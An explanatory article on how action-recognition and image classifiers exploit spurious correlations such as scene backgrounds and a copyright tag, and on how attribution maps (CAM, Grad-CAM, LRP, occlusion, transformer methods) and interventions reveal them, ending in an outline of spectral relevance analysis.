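# Models that predict correctly for the wrong reasons: spurious correlations in action recognition and what attribution maps reveal about them

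## Why a correct prediction can rest on the wrong evidence

Action recognition is the task of naming the action a person performs in a photograph or video clip, such as "playing tennis" or "brushing hair". Researchers train a neural network on thousands of labelled clips, then measure its accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of clips from the same source that were not used in training. A network can score well on this test without using the person's movement. Most tennis takes place on tennis courts, so a network that recognises the court will usually name the action correctly. *Mimetics* (Weinzaepfel and Rogez, 2019) reports that a court leads to the answer "playing tennis" whatever the people on it are doing. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) says that networks may "make correct predictions for wrong reasons". Its example is a network that recognises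 a classroom or a whiteboard and answers "giving a lecture", though the person may be eating or dancing.

Attribution maps and interventions can help show whether a network is using the wrong evidence. An attribution map highlights the parts of the input that contributed to the prediction, which suggests what the network relies on. An intervention tests this by changing one part of the input, for instance by swapping the background, and measuring how the prediction changes. Accuracy on a held-out test set cannot replace either method, partly because of how researchers collect the clips.

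### The datasets

Most work on this problem uses a few public datasets. One of these, *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012), contains 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions. The clips of each action are divided into 25 groups of four to seven, and clips in the same group share features such as the background or the actors. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) reports that the UCF101 clips come from only about 2,500 distinct videos, one of which supplied seven clips of the same person brushing their hair.

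HMDB51 is smaller and more mixed. For *HMDB*, Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues (2011) had students watch digitised films, archive footage and web video and mark segments that showed a single unambiguous action. This produced 6,766 clips of 51 actions, though the official download page, Serre Lab's *HMDB51*, lists 6,849.

Kay and colleagues built Kinetics-400 from 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, with at least 400 clips for each of 400 actions. They searched for videos whose titles matched the action, ran a still-image classifier for that action over the frames, and cut clips around the frames with the strongest response. Crowd workers then watched the clips without sound, and a clip entered the dataset if at least three of up to five workers confirmed the action. The classifier probably favours moments when a single frame already looks like the action,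 which helps a network that does not use movement.

*The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset, Something-Something, for which crowd workers picked a template such as "Dropping something into something", chose the objects and filmed the action. The designers worried that networks would "cheat" by recognising the object in one frame and inferring the action from hand position or camera shake. They therefore grouped actions that look alike and encouraged workers to film several of them with the same object. Some groups include both a real and a pretended action, such as "Poking something" and "Pretending to poke something". The first version contained 108,499 videos of 174 actions. *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues,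 2018) describes Something-Something V2, which has 220,847 videos of the same actions.

These choices affect how much a still picture reveals about the action. Kuehne and colleagues trained classifiers on "gist", a coarse description of a scene's layout computed from three frames of each clip. On UCF Sports, an older set of nine sports, gist reached 60.0% accuracy, slightly more than the 58.6% from a standard set of features that included motion. Their explanation was that most sports are tied to a place, with ball games usually happening on grass and swimming in water. On HMDB51, the features that included motion did better than gist, as a dataset designer would want, reaching 20.2% against 13.4%, though both figures are low by later standards.

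In Something-Something V2, the order of events carries much of the information about the label. Mahdisoltani and colleagues gave an image network only the middle frame of each video, and it reached 13.3% accuracy. Averaging its predictions over 48 frames, which discards their order, raised accuracy to 17.6%. A recurrent network that processed the same kind of frame features in sequence reached 31.7%, and the group's own video model reached about 50%.

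### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the collected data but isn't part of what the label means, such as the link between tennis courts and "playing tennis". A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation, and it scores well for as long as the correlation holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position.

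Writers on machine learning use "spurious" in several senses. In statistics it means that a correlation is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that only 12 of the 287 papers they reviewed relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers the objection was that the correlation fails to hold on other data, and in 104 that the feature is irrelevant to the task. Others objected that a human would not use the feature or that using it does harm, and many raised more than one of these objections. So a remark like "the model is right for the wrong reason" combines three questions that can have different answers: what feature the model uses, whether that feature is part of what the label means, and whether it will still accompany the label in other data.

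Whether a network uses a correlation in its training data depends partly on the network's design. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used the shortcut based on position, so it would have learned a different rule from the same pictures.

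Measurements on a network cannot settle whether a feature is part of a label's meaning. *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition* (2022) searched YouTube for Kinetics-400 actions in unusual places and found only 104 of the 400 suitable, because some names specify the scene, as "biking through snow" does, and some actions restrict it, as "jumping into pool" does. Snow is part of what a network has to recognize in "biking through snow". Objects raise the same difficulty. Kinetics-400 has separate classes for playing the violin and playing the trumpet, and the instrument is what separates them by definition. Kay and colleagues mention clips of people texting while driving a car. The car is part of the meaning of "driving a car" but only background for "texting", and such a clip will probably carry only one of the two labels, although both are classes in the dataset.

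Whether a feature will keep occurring with the label depends on where the model will be used. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which correlate because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable, so a person could predict tides fairly well from the brightness. A swimming pool is a similarly dependable sign of swimming, though it would mislead a model shown someone mopping the poolside. Other correlations break easily. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, describe a person throwing a frisbee on a soccer field, whom a model will likely label "playing soccer". Bell and Wang found that researchers who require correlations to "generalise" rarely specify to which other data. Almost any correlation would break on some conceivable collection of clips, so the requirement means little unless someone specifies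 the collection.

### Two models with the same score

Two models can get the same test score using different evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model must distinguish playing tennis from dancing, in clips filmed on a tennis court or in a dance studio. The held-out test set contains 1,000 clips. In 950 of them, the setting matches the action. In the other 50, people dance on the court or play tennis in the studio. Model A classifies clips by movement and gets 5% of them wrong, regardless of the setting. Model B classifies clips only by setting, answering "playing tennis" for every court and "dancing" for every studio, so it gets the 50 mismatched clips wrong and also has a 5% error rate.

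| Test clips | Number | Model A correct (average) | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting matches action | 950 | 902.5 (95%) | 950 (100%) |
| Setting does not match | 50 | 47.5 (95%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

The overall scores are identical. Let q be the fraction of clips in which the setting matches. Model B is right on exactly those clips, so its accuracy is q. Model A's accuracy is 0.95q + 0.95(1 − q), which is 0.95 for every q.

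| Fraction of matching clips, q | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 95% | 0% |

At q = 0.5 the setting carries no information about the action, so Model B performs at chance. At q = 0 Model B is always wrong, because the setting always matches the other of the two actions.

Two models' accuracies on a test set can differ by at most the fraction of clips on which they give different answers, because only on those clips can one be right and the other wrong. A test set drawn in the same way as the training set has the same correlations, so a rule based on the setting agrees with a rule based on movement on most clips. Models A and B disagree on an average of 95 clips in 1,000. Model B is right on an average of 47.5 of these, where the setting is typical and Model A makes a mistake, and Model A is right on the other 47.5, where the setting is misleading.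 Both models therefore have an expected accuracy of 95%, which a test set of 100,000 clips from the same source would only measure more precisely.

Careful splitting of the data does not stop a network from predicting correctly from the wrong evidence. Soomro and colleagues recommended testing on groups of clips that were absent from training, and Goyal and colleagues kept each worker's videos on one side of the split. These precautions stop a network from scoring by remembering a particular room or person, but it can still use the fact that tennis in general happens on courts. Kuehne and colleagues also kept clips from the same video file on one side, and they balanced their splits so that properties such as camera position and video quality occurred in the same proportions in training and testing. This balancing makes comparisons between systems fair, but it also carries any link between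 those properties and the actions over into the test.

The test score is still a sound estimate of accuracy on future clips of the same kind, and for someone who will only ever have such clips, Model B is as good as Model A. If the setting matched in 970 of the 1,000 clips, Model B would score 97%, higher than Model A, and anyone choosing by test score would choose it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a medical case of this kind, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The best-scoring rule on data from those doctors has to use the ink, but a patient whom no doctor has yet examined has no ink marks.

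D'Amour et al. (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out accuracy, since nothing in the procedure then selects the one its users want. They trained networks that were identical except for the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The networks had near-equal held-out scores but diverged on tests that departed from the training conditions, in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately trained different models on the same data by penalizing them for being sensitive to the same input features. Three of the models gave identical answers to most training and validation questions about photographs, but their attribution maps highlighted different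 parts of the picture.

Two rules that fit the training data equally well are not necessarily equally likely to emerge from training. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, and that a network will favour a spurious feature when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn. A green field is plausibly easier to learn than the swing of an arm over two seconds of video. Experiments are needed to measure how large this effect is in real action models.

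### Scoring the mismatched clips separately

In the invented example, Model A scores 95% on the 50 mismatched clips in the test set and Model B scores 0%, but averaging over all the clips hid the difference. D'Amour and colleagues call the remedy a stratified evaluation, which means dividing an ordinary test set by some feature and comparing the accuracy in each part. A common way to summarise the result is the worst-group error. If each combination of label and setting is a group, with share p and error e, the average error is the sum of p × e over the groups, while the worst-group error is the largest e. Models A and B both have an average error of 5%, but their worst-group errors are 5% and 100% respectively.

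A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on a small group of images. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of images in which waterbirds appear mostly against water and landbirds mostly against land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. A model that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would still be 98.8% accurate on the training set.

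Stratifying an action dataset by setting is difficult because most action datasets do not record the setting of each clip. Choi and colleagues had to estimate it for Kinetics clips with a separate scene classifier. The groups may also be too small. Kinetics-400 has 100 test clips for each action, so a mismatch rate of 5% would leave five mismatched clips per action, too few to say much about any one action. Even when performance differs between groups, the cause may be unclear. Kay and colleagues noticed that their classifier seemed to do better on adults wrestling in a ring than on children wrestling at home, but they could not tell whether age or scene made the difference because the two changed together. Separating them would require an intervention that changes the scene and leaves the wrestlers as they are. D'Amour and colleagues call comparing a model's predictions on the original and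 altered inputs a contrastive evaluation.

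## How attribution maps are computed for photographs and video

An attribution map scores how much each part of an input contributes to one possible answer, such as "playing tennis". Researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. The map can help them choose what to alter when they want to change an input and compare the predictions. Methods define contribution differently, so two maps of the same prediction can highlight different places.

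### Class activation mapping (CAM)

Researchers designed most of the older methods for convolutional networks. Each layer in these networks produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position in the picture. Early layers respond to edges and colours, while late layers respond to larger patterns such as faces or wheels and produce much coarser grids.

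Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks with a simple final stage. Such a network adds up each of its last feature maps over all positions, multiplies each total by a weight it has learned for the class, and sums the results to get the class score S:

S = w₁ × (total of map 1) + w₂ × (total of map 2) + …

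The order of the additions makes no difference, so the same score results from first taking the weighted sum at each position (x, y) and then adding up the positions:

M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Here f₁(x, y) is the value of the first feature map at that position, and M is the class activation map. The values of M add up to the class score S, so M divides the score among the positions. The last step enlarges M from a small grid to the size of the picture.

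Zhou and colleagues applied this method to photographs of actions. The maps for "brushing teeth" and "cutting trees" marked the toothbrush and the chainsaw but left the people holding them mostly unmarked. That alone doesn't show that the model used a shortcut, since a toothbrush is arguably part of what "brushing teeth" means.

CAM works only if the class score is a weighted sum of the last feature maps. Many networks of the time had further layers between those maps and the score. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers and retrain, which lowered classification performance by 1–2% in most cases. The resulting map described the modified network.

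### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed this restriction by using gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to a value inside the network is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. Grad-CAM computes this gradient at every position of every feature map in a late layer, usually the last convolutional one. It averages the gradients over each feature map and uses each average as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative results with zero.

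The table works through an invented example with two feature maps of 2×2 positions.

| Position | Map 1 | Gradient for map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient for map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.6 | 4 | −0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average gradient (weight) | | 0.5 | | −0.25 | | |

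At the top left, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2. At the bottom left it is 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 4 = −1, which becomes 0. The finished map is brightest at the top left.

Averaging the gradients discards information about where they were large. In the example, the score is much more sensitive to map 1 at the top right (0.9) than at the top left (0.1), but both positions get a weight of 0.5. A variant, HiResCAM, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes, instead multiplies each value by its own gradient. That gives 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 at the top left and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 at the top right, so the brightest position moves. In a network with CAM's simple final stage, the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map. Averaging then loses no information, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values.

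Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they wanted to show only evidence for the class, and because the maps otherwise sometimes highlighted more than that class. As a result, the bottom left position in the example, which lowers the score, looks the same as the bottom right, which has no effect.

A Grad-CAM map also doesn't show how high the class score is. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a picture of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" a probability near zero. The map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that software typically rescales each map before drawing it. A class with a probability near zero can therefore have a map as bright as that of the predicted class.

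### Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)

CAM and Grad-CAM stop at a late layer and enlarge a coarse grid. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, continues back to the individual pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score and treat it as a quantity to share out. Each unit in the network passes its share, called its relevance, back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit i has activation a and a connection of weight w to unit j, its contribution is z = a × w, and the basic rule is:

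relevance passed from j to i = (contribution of i to j ÷ sum of all contributions to j) × relevance of j

Suppose the output score is 10 and three units contributed 8, 4 and −2 to it. These contributions are the units' relevances. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to the first unit, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance, or 6 and 2. The relevance of a unit that feeds several others is the sum of what it receives from them. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores sum to the output score.

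Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample that this conservation property does not guarantee a sensible map. If relevance were divided in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, the three units in the example above would receive about 5.7, 2.9 and 1.4. These values still sum to 10, but the third unit, which lowered the score, appears to have raised it.

Researchers therefore have to choose among several rules. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) lists some of them. One counts only positive contributions, which would give the three units about 6.7, 3.3 and 0. Another slightly enlarges the denominator, because the basic rule produces enormous values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. A "flat" rule for the lowest layers shares relevance equally among all inputs, regardless of what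 they contributed. Differences between two LRP maps may therefore come from the rules rather than the network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues distinguish LRP from methods that use the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A gradient measures how the score would respond to a change in the pixels, while LRP divides the score that the network produced among them. If a score equals 3 × a and the feature a is absent, so that a = 0, the gradient is 3 but the relevance is 0. Because relevance scores are additive, a researcher can also sum them separately over the person and the background and compare the totals.

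### Occlusion

Occlusion uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A sharp drop meant the square was covering something the prediction depended on. They wanted to find out whether the network was identifying the object or using its surroundings, and in their examples the probability dropped when the square covered the object. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the prediction to "tennis ball".

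Another of their pictures showed a car with writing on it. The strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the writing, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. A pattern can therefore produce a strong response inside a network without being what the classification depends on most.

Occlusion makes many small interventions on the input, so its scores measure real changes in the output, but they can still mislead. If a court and a racket are each enough for the answer "playing tennis", covering either one leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears to matter on the map. The grey square also produces pictures unlike any in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) blurs regions instead of blanking them to reduce this risk. Occlusion also needs a separate run of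 the network for every position of the square.

### Adding time

An attribution map for a network that processes a clip needs a time axis. Video networks such as I3D and R(2+1)D use filters that extend across neighbouring frames, and their feature maps shrink in time as well as in space. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues report in *SWAG-V* that the last feature maps of both networks have 7×7 positions and 2 time steps. Those of C3D, another video network, have 14×14 positions and 2 time steps. CAM and Grad-CAM produce a map of the same size as the last feature maps and then stretch it over all the frames.

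Hartley and colleagues tested R(2+1)D on clips of 16 frames. At the usual frame size of 112×112 pixels, each of the map's 98 values covers a block of 16×16 pixels over 8 frames. Stretching the map interpolates smoothly between blocks but can't recover what happened within them. In one clip of slalom skiing, the map failed to locate the skier. In a clip of capoeira, a Brazilian martial art, the maps highlighted the middle of the frame instead of following the person's movements. A bright patch on the background beside a moving person may therefore come from the coarse grid.

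Other methods avoid the stretching. Gradients with respect to the input give a score for every pixel in every frame, but the result often looks like noise. Hartley and colleagues average such scores over superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels that they extend through time so that a patch can follow a moving limb. Perturbation methods can hide parts of a clip in space and time, but Hartley and colleagues report that one of them, Extremal Perturbation 3D, takes about 2,000 passes through the network.

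*Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, by Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, computes maps for networks that read frames one after another, using a procedure similar to LRP with positive contributions only. A contrastive version subtracts a second map, computed with the signs of the class weights reversed, to cancel evidence that other classes share. The plain map marked the surfer in a surfing clip from UCF101 and the player in a clip of a basketball dunk, while the contrastive map marked the waves and the hoop. Over about 2,000 videos, the brightest point of the plain map fell on or near the person 67.1% of the time, against 35.0% for the contrastive map.

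Both maps describe the same network, which had 83.3% accuracy on UCF101. The plain map shows what contributed to "surfing", including features that also support other actions, while the contrastive map shows what separates "surfing" from the other actions. Someone might conclude from the plain maps alone that the network recognised the person's action, or from the contrastive maps alone that it ignored the person. Neither type of map measures how much the score for "surfing" would fall if the waves were missing.

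### Transformers and other recent networks

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, instead of producing the final feature maps that CAM and Grad-CAM use. It also adds a class token, from which it usually computes its prediction. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens, using a matrix of weights for how much each token contributes to every other.

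To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, researchers arrange its patch tokens in a grid that matches their positions in the image. A 224×224-pixel image split into 16×16-pixel patches has 196 patch tokens, which form a 14×14 grid. Wall and colleagues point out that arranging the tokens this way does not mean the transformer keeps information in its original position. By the late layers, a token at the person's position may carry much information from the background.

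Vision transformers also have no single layer or quantity that corresponds to a feature map. Candidates include the tokens before attention, the attention weights and the outputs of several later steps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a normalisation layer in the last block as the common choice. The exact position matters because, if the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last block no longer affect the score. Their gradients are zero, so a Grad-CAM map taken there is blank. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a related method on vision transformers and found that most did not fully explain how they had adapted it, so readers often can't tell what the heat maps represent.

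Attention weights seem to offer a more direct route. A method called attention rollout combines them across layers. As Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, set out, it updates a matrix R at each layer:

new R = ½ × (A + I) × old R

A is the layer's attention matrix, averaged over its attention heads. I is the identity matrix, which represents the part of each token that passes through the layer unchanged. The class token's row in the final R gives a score for each patch. The calculation does not use the class score, so the map is the same for "playing tennis" and "dancing" and cannot show why the network chose one over the other.

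Later methods add information about the class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes how Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended relevance propagation to transformers, including their attention layers and skip connections. In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), Su and Luo combine the class token's attention to each patch with the patch's content and the gradient of the class score. They keep the negative values that Grad-CAM removes. For a picture of an elephant and a zebra, their map for the elephant class showed the elephant as evidence for the class and the zebra as evidence against it, and the map for the zebra class showed the reverse.

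Video transformers use tokens that each cover a patch over several consecutive frames. In *Emoception*, Xia, Khan and colleagues (2026) made maps for ViViT, a transformer they had trained to predict changes in players' arousal from video game footage. They multiplied the attention weights in each layer by the gradients of the class score, kept the positive part and combined the layers much as attention rollout does. They then arranged the class token's scores on a grid of space and time and copied the scores for each time step to the frames it covered. *STAA* (2024) describes a method that derives the importance of both places and frames from a video transformer's attention values.

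Some newer video networks, such as VideoMamba, have neither final feature maps nor attention matrices. VideoMamba processes tokens in sequence and accumulates information in a state of fixed size. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) splits the final state of each layer into one contribution per token. Each contribution is reduced by every step between its token and the end of the sequence. The split is exact, but relating the contributions to the class score requires an approximation, because later layers transform the output of earlier ones. The order of processing can also distort a map. In one of VideoMamba's two directions, the first frame comes last, immediately before the classifier reads the state, so a method may give that frame too much credit.

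Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers. Attention rollout, which they could compute for only one of the seven transformer designs, gave stable maps that located objects poorly.

### Faithfulness

An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it marks the parts of the input the model uses, whether or not the map looks reasonable to a person. If a network recognises lectures by their whiteboards, a faithful map marks the whiteboard, even though a map that marked the lecturer would look more reasonable.

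Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing maps with the results of occlusion on 2,510 photographs. They ranked the regions of each photograph by both methods and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM's correlation with occlusion was 0.254, higher than CAM's 0.208 but still weak.

Most later tests remove parts of the input in order of their scores on the map. In the deletion test, the researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records the model's score for the class after each step. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the score curve. The insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is better.

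Good results on these tests can have other causes. Hartley and colleagues included a filter that marks edges in the frames without using the network. With its output averaged over superpixels, the filter scored 0.162 on deletion and 0.298 on insertion. The network's own plain gradients scored 0.188 and 0.302, so the edge filter did better on deletion and almost as well on insertion. Superpixel size also affected the results, with small superpixels improving the deletion score and large ones improving the insertion score.

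How well a map locates the labelled object is separate from how faithful it is to the model. Su and Luo measured faithfulness by removing patches from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and taking the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On one dataset, faithfulness was 0.475 when they combined all 12 layers of the transformer and 0.463 when they combined only the last eight. But the eight-layer maps overlapped much better with the labelled objects, scoring 0.370 against 0.284 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Su and Luo chose eight layers. They describe both measures as indirect proxies, since nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary network. Researchers can get closer to a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether the maps reveal it.

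### Location and property

Even a perfectly faithful attribution map shows only where the evidence is, not which property of that region the network uses. In Selvaraju and colleagues' picture of a cat, Grad-CAM marked the cat, but the map was too coarse to show why the network had predicted "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. They combined it with a finer gradient-based map, which highlighted the stripes, ears and eyes. The finer map narrows down the location, but the network might still be using the stripes' colour, spacing or direction.

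In action recognition, the most important ambiguity is whether a network relied on appearance or movement. Vasu and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot whose network correctly recognises "put-down plate". The network may have recognised the plate and guessed the action, or recognised the downward movement and guessed the object. A single map would mark the same region in both cases, but a network that relies on the plate's appearance may fail when a hand covers the plate, while one that relies on the movement may fail when someone lowers a different object. Vasu and colleagues therefore compute separate masks for places and for moments.

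A bright region on a swimmer could reflect the swimsuit, the horizontal pose or the stroke, so a map centred on the person is weak evidence that the network recognises the action. Bright regions in the background are also ambiguous, because the network could be responding to the background's appearance or to its motion, which may come from waves or a shaking camera.

A researcher has to change one property at a time to find out which one matters. Replacing every frame of the swimming clip with a copy of the first frame removes the movement but keeps the pool, the swimsuit and the swimmer's starting pose. If the score for "swimming" stays the same, the network did not need the movement to recognise that clip, even if the attribution map is brightest on the swimmer's arms.

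## Photographs of horses, and of doctors and nurses

In two early cases, heat maps led researchers to shortcuts in classifiers of still photographs. One classifier recognised objects such as horses, and the other told doctors from nurses. Neither case involved an action dataset. In both, the maps highlighted something unexpected, so researchers looked through the pictures for a correlation that would explain it, then changed the pictures or the training data to see what happened. Studies of action recognition have since followed similar steps.

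### The tag on the horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that tests whether a model can tell which of 20 kinds of object appear in each picture. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on this task, and Lapuschkin and colleagues later examined both in more detail. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It describes the edges in small patches of a picture, measures how the patches differ from 256 typical patterns, and combines the results into one long list of numbers. Its score for each kind of object is a weighted sum of these numbers. The other model was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

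The benchmark measures performance by average precision, which depends on how well a model ranks the test pictures. A model gets 100% for "horse" if it scores every picture with a horse above every picture without one.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
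| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The two models scored almost equally on horses, although the network scored 12 points higher on average. The Fisher vector classifier scored below 60% on each of the other five animals in the dataset, so its score for horses was unusually high, but the score alone does not show why.

In one photograph, the network's LRP map marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's map was brightest in the bottom left corner, over a small copyright tag. The average of the Fisher vector maps for many horse pictures was also bright there. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the dataset and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The tagged pictures came from the same horse photography website. Researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing the tags. They were about as common in the test pictures as in the training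 pictures, so a model that used them scored better on the test.

The researchers edited the pictures to test whether the tag affected the predictions. After they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. The bright patch disappeared from the classifier's map, and the rest stayed the same. The network's prediction and map hardly changed. The researchers also pasted the tag into the corner of a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had recognised the car before the edit, but afterwards it predicted "horse".

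The classifier no longer predicted "horse" once the tag was removed, so the rest of the picture, including the horse, was not enough. It did predict "horse" when the tag was added to the picture of the car, so the tag could produce that answer without a horse, although the meadow may have helped.

The edits covered only example pictures, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared the models' recall, the share of horse pictures they detected, on tagged and untagged pictures across the whole test set. The Fisher vector classifier had considerably higher recall on tagged pictures, while the tag made little difference to the network's recall. If the tagged pictures, which came from one website, were easier for some other reason, such as a clearer view of the horse, the network would probably have done better on them too.

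The Fisher vector classifier also relied on backgrounds. Its maps for boats mostly marked the water, and parts of a boat that hid the water often counted as evidence against "boat". It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", while the network's map still marked the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat. Neither water nor a copyright tag is part of what the labels mean, but water will appear with boats in most collections of photographs, whereas the tag appears with horses only in pictures from one website.

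To compare this reliance across classes, Bach and colleagues used the rectangles annotators had drawn around the objects. They divided the average relevance per pixel outside the rectangle by the average inside it, so a higher ratio means that the classifier relies more on the surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier had especially high ratios for boats and aeroplanes. Its ratio for sheep was low, but its maps suggested that it recognised the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's shape. It scored 24 points below the network on sheep. A model with a low ratio can therefore still rely on a poor cue if that cue lies on the object.

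Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why only one model relied on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate numbers for eight areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters), which makes it easy to give a large weight to a pattern near one corner. PASCAL VOC is also small and lacks variety, whereas the network had already learned about horses from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include "zebra" and "sorrel". The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the models differed in design and earlier training, and the network was trained on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC instead of the 2007 one.

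### The name Clever Hans

Lapuschkin and colleagues call reliance on a spurious correlation "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that many people in early twentieth-century Germany believed could do arithmetic. Hans's owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked a question, and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a circus manager and a zoo director, concluded that there was no trick.

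The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions, whether that person knew the answer, and whether the horse could see them. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, explains that Hans was right only when the people questioning and watching him knew the answer. He was responding to unintentional changes in their tension and posture.

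Pfungst's experiments resemble cutting the tag out of a horse picture, because he took away the cue and Hans stopped answering correctly. Critics have objected that he never deliberately produced the cues to make Hans give wrong answers, which would have been like pasting the tag onto a picture of a car.

The name "Clever Hans" is now used well beyond photographs. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review, applies it to medical imaging models that use hospital identifiers and to language models that pick up on patterns in prompts. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* borrows a related term from Sturm, who calls a system a "horse" if it appears to solve a problem but does not. Whether the Fisher vector classifier fits that definition depends on whether the problem is ranking the pictures in this benchmark, which it did well, or recognising horses, which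 it did much less well.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Studying maps one at a time is slow work for a dataset of thousands of pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts a model's maps into groups so that a person can look at a few examples from each. For a class such as "horse", the researchers:

1. compute an LRP map for every picture of the class;
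2. shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20×20, by adding up the relevance within each cell of a grid;
3. link each map to the few maps most similar to it;
4. look for groups of maps that have many links to each other and few to the rest;
5. inspect the groups and work out what they have in common.

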